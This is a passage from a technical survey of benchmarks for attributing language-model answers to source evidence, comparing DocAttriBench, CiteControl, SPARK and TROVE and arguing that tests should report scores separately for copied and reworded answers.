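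| Source of the questions | Extractive answers | Reworded answers |
|---|---|---|
| DocVQA, scanned documents | 86.5% | 88.0% |
| VisualMRC, web pages | 89% | 91.8% |
| SlideVQA, presentation slides | 87.5% | 92.3% |
| LongDocURL, long documents | 71.3% | 74.6% |

The differences are small given that each sample has at most 100 examples and each score has a margin of error of roughly five to nine points. The filter may also have kept different examples for each kind of answer, so the results suggest only that rewording did not harm the labels.

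The rewording may also be slight. If the original answer is a date, a full sentence containing that date is still easy to find with a string search, like the paraphrased QuoteSum answers that kept their names. The filter also removes answers that need several parts of the page, so the benchmark has few conclusions drawn from combined evidence.

The labels are contributive because they come from masking. A second model, InternVL2.5-8B, gave some independent confirmation. Masking the labelled part made the answer less likely in 89% of cases, and the average drop was four times as large as for a random area of the same size. But this measures how models respond to an answer they are given, so it doesn't show what a model relies on when it works out its own answer.

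### Evidence that differs from the answer in known ways

Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, reused labels from four collections with known evidence and sorted the questions by how the answer relates to that evidence. Their benchmark, CiteControl, covers three kinds of reasoning: taking the answer from a single document, following a chain of facts to the answer, and combining facts into a new one, such as the time between two events. It also labels each document as explicit if the answer appears there word for word, or implicit if the document is necessary but doesn't contain the answer.

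One of their examples asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document states that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. The second document is explicit because it contains the date. The first is implicit, and a string search for the date would miss it.

Each question comes with about 20 documents, and the model has to answer it and cite documents. The score is the share of necessary documents among the model's first n + 1 citations, where n is the number of necessary documents. It counts only questions that the model answered correctly, which separates bad citations from bad answers. The table shows four of the 18 models, plus two search methods that were given the question and the correct answer.

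| Method | RepliQA: one document, explicit | BoolQ-M: one document, yes or no | MuSiQue: chains of facts | NeoQA: chains and combined facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, word matching | 98.5 | 68.3 | 48.7 | 70.8 |
| Dragon, search by meaning | 99.4 | 100 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 95.4 | 97.6 | 53.5 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
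| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |

BM25 loses 30 points when the answer changes from a copied phrase to "yes" or "no", while most language models lose none. The language models keep their scores partly because the distractors in BoolQ-M are random paragraphs about other subjects, so a model only has to recognise the topic. In RepliQA, by contrast, the distractors come mainly from the same document as the evidence.

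Every model has more trouble citing the evidence for an answer that depends on a chain of facts. Models were most likely to find the document that contained the answer and missed more of the documents for the earlier steps, and most models cited too few documents. On NeoQA, most models cited better when no document contained the answer than when one did. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that an exact match biases models towards citing that document correctly and overlooking the others. If so, copied wording can cause a model, like a string search, to miss the rest of the evidence.

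A drawback of scoring only correct answers is that each model is scored on different questions. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, scored 50.0 on MuSiQue after correctly answering only about 27 questions (1.1%). CiteControl's answers also average only one to about six words, so it doesn't cover long reworded sentences. Its labels are explicitly corroborative, meaning a model should cite the evidence even if it could have answered without it.

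### How the mix of answers decides the ranking

An invented example shows why it matters how many reworded answers a test contains. Suppose method A traces 90% of copied answers correctly but only 30% of reworded ones. Method B manages 75% and 70%. If r is the share of reworded answers in the test, then

score of A = 90 × (1 − r) + 30 × r = 90 − 60r

score of B = 75 × (1 − r) + 70 × r = 75 − 5r

| Share of reworded answers | Method A | Method B |
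|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 75 |
| 20% | 78 | 74 |
| 27.3% | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| 50% | 60 | 72.5 |
| 100% | 30 | 70 |

The scores are equal when 15 = 55r, so B leads once more than about 27% of the answers are reworded, even though neither method has changed. A test of only copied spans would put A ahead by 15 points, even if a product's users mostly saw reworded answers.

CiteControl contains a real example of this. BM25 beats Phi-4-Mini by 3.1 points on RepliQA's copied answers and loses by 29.3 points on BoolQ-M's yes-or-no answers. In a test that mixed the two, Phi-4-Mini would lead once yes-or-no answers made up more than about 10% of the total (3.1 / (3.1 + 29.3)). The two collections differ in more than wording, so the exact figure would not carry over to other tests.

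No mix of copied and reworded answers is right for every purpose, and nobody has a representative count of copying in current products. Evaluators should therefore publish a separate score for each, so that readers can weight them for their own use.

### What a test should report

Two groups of answers are a minimum. It is better to sort answers into several bands by how much wording they share with the correct evidence, as Goo and colleagues did with their questions about research papers. Density suits this better than coverage, which can be high without any copying. Each band has to be large enough to distinguish methods. For a score p on n answers, the margin of error is about

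1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

At a score of 70%, a margin of five points takes about 320 answers per band, more than Verifiability-Granular has statements in total.

Each band also needs a string-match baseline. In TROVE, BM25 had an F1 of about 36 for finding source sentences and Gemini 1.5 Pro had about 65, so Gemini did more than match words. Evaluators should state what the baseline searched for, since BM25 would have scored lower on BoolQ-M if its query had not included the question.

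When several sources would each be sufficient, a test should accept any of them. In SPARK, 755 of the 1,332 facts (57%) match two or more spans. If a test counted only one randomly chosen span per fact as correct, a method that always returned a single valid span would score only about 70%, assuming each span is sufficient. The lost points would come from duplicated evidence, which also confounds removal tests, rather than from a fault in the method.

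Putting every valid source on one list isn't enough either. Suppose passages A and A′ both give George Harrison's date of birth, and B gives the release date of *Wonderwall Music*. To support his age at the time, a reader needs B and one of the other two. A method that returns A and B has found everything necessary, while one that returns A and A′ has missed the release date. Against a single list of all three passages, both get an F1 of 0.8. The label should instead consist of acceptable sets, here {A, B} and {A′, B}, with

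score = highest F1 between the returned passages and any acceptable set

The first method then scores 1 and the second 0.5.

Finally, anyone who publishes a test should state which sense of attribution its labels record. A removal method may score badly on labels for support because it correctly gives no credit to a passage that supports the answer but did not influence it.

| Test | Scores by overlap | String-match baseline | Several acceptable sources | What the labels record |
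|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK | No, only the average overlap | No | Recorded, but a method must find them all | Support |
| TROVE | No, but it labels the type of relation | Yes | One list per sentence | Support, though it aims to trace origin |
| DocAttriBench | Extractive and reworded answers, in a sample | No | No, the filter removes ambiguous questions | Influence |
| CiteControl | By type of relation | Yes | One set per question | Support, stated explicitly |

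None of these tests meets all four requirements. CiteControl comes closest, and SPARK already has the information on alternative sources that a better scoring rule would need.

### Disputed labels and artificial text

There are good reasons to keep using copied answers. A copying tool records the exact source of a span, whereas trained people disagree about how to label reworded text, and disagree even more about inferences. Much of the material in tests of rewording is also artificial. BoolQ-M replaces real names with fictional ones, NeoQA's news articles are synthetic, and Llama 70B wrote SynQA's questions. A method that does well on such material might do badly on the questions people actually ask.

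Random mistakes in the labels do less damage than one might expect. Suppose a share e of the labels for reworded answers is wrong, and neither method matches a wrong label. Both methods' scores on reworded answers shrink by the factor 1 − e. If 23% of the labels were wrong, equal to the share of mismatches in the Paper-VISA sample, method A's score would fall from 30 to 23 and method B's from 70 to 54. B would still overtake A once reworded answers made up about 33% of the test, compared with 27% if all the labels were right.

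Labelling mistakes are worse when they depend on wording. If annotators mainly see candidate documents that share words with the answer, the labels will favour a method that matches words, and a larger test will not correct this. Whoever builds the test should have people read the documents themselves for at least some of the answers that share few words with their sources.

Collections of copied answers are artificial too. Nobody has shown that QuoteSum's deliberately copied answers resemble what current products write. The best material would be answers that real systems gave to real questions. Some statements in these answers would have no support, and an attribution method should return nothing for them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that TROVE lacks such cases because its texts come from existing datasets and not directly from language models.

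Labelling such answers by hand would take a moderate amount of time. For four bands of 320 sentences, with two people checking each sentence, it would take about 250 hours at the pace of TROVE's annotators, and longer if the annotators had no model suggestions to start from.
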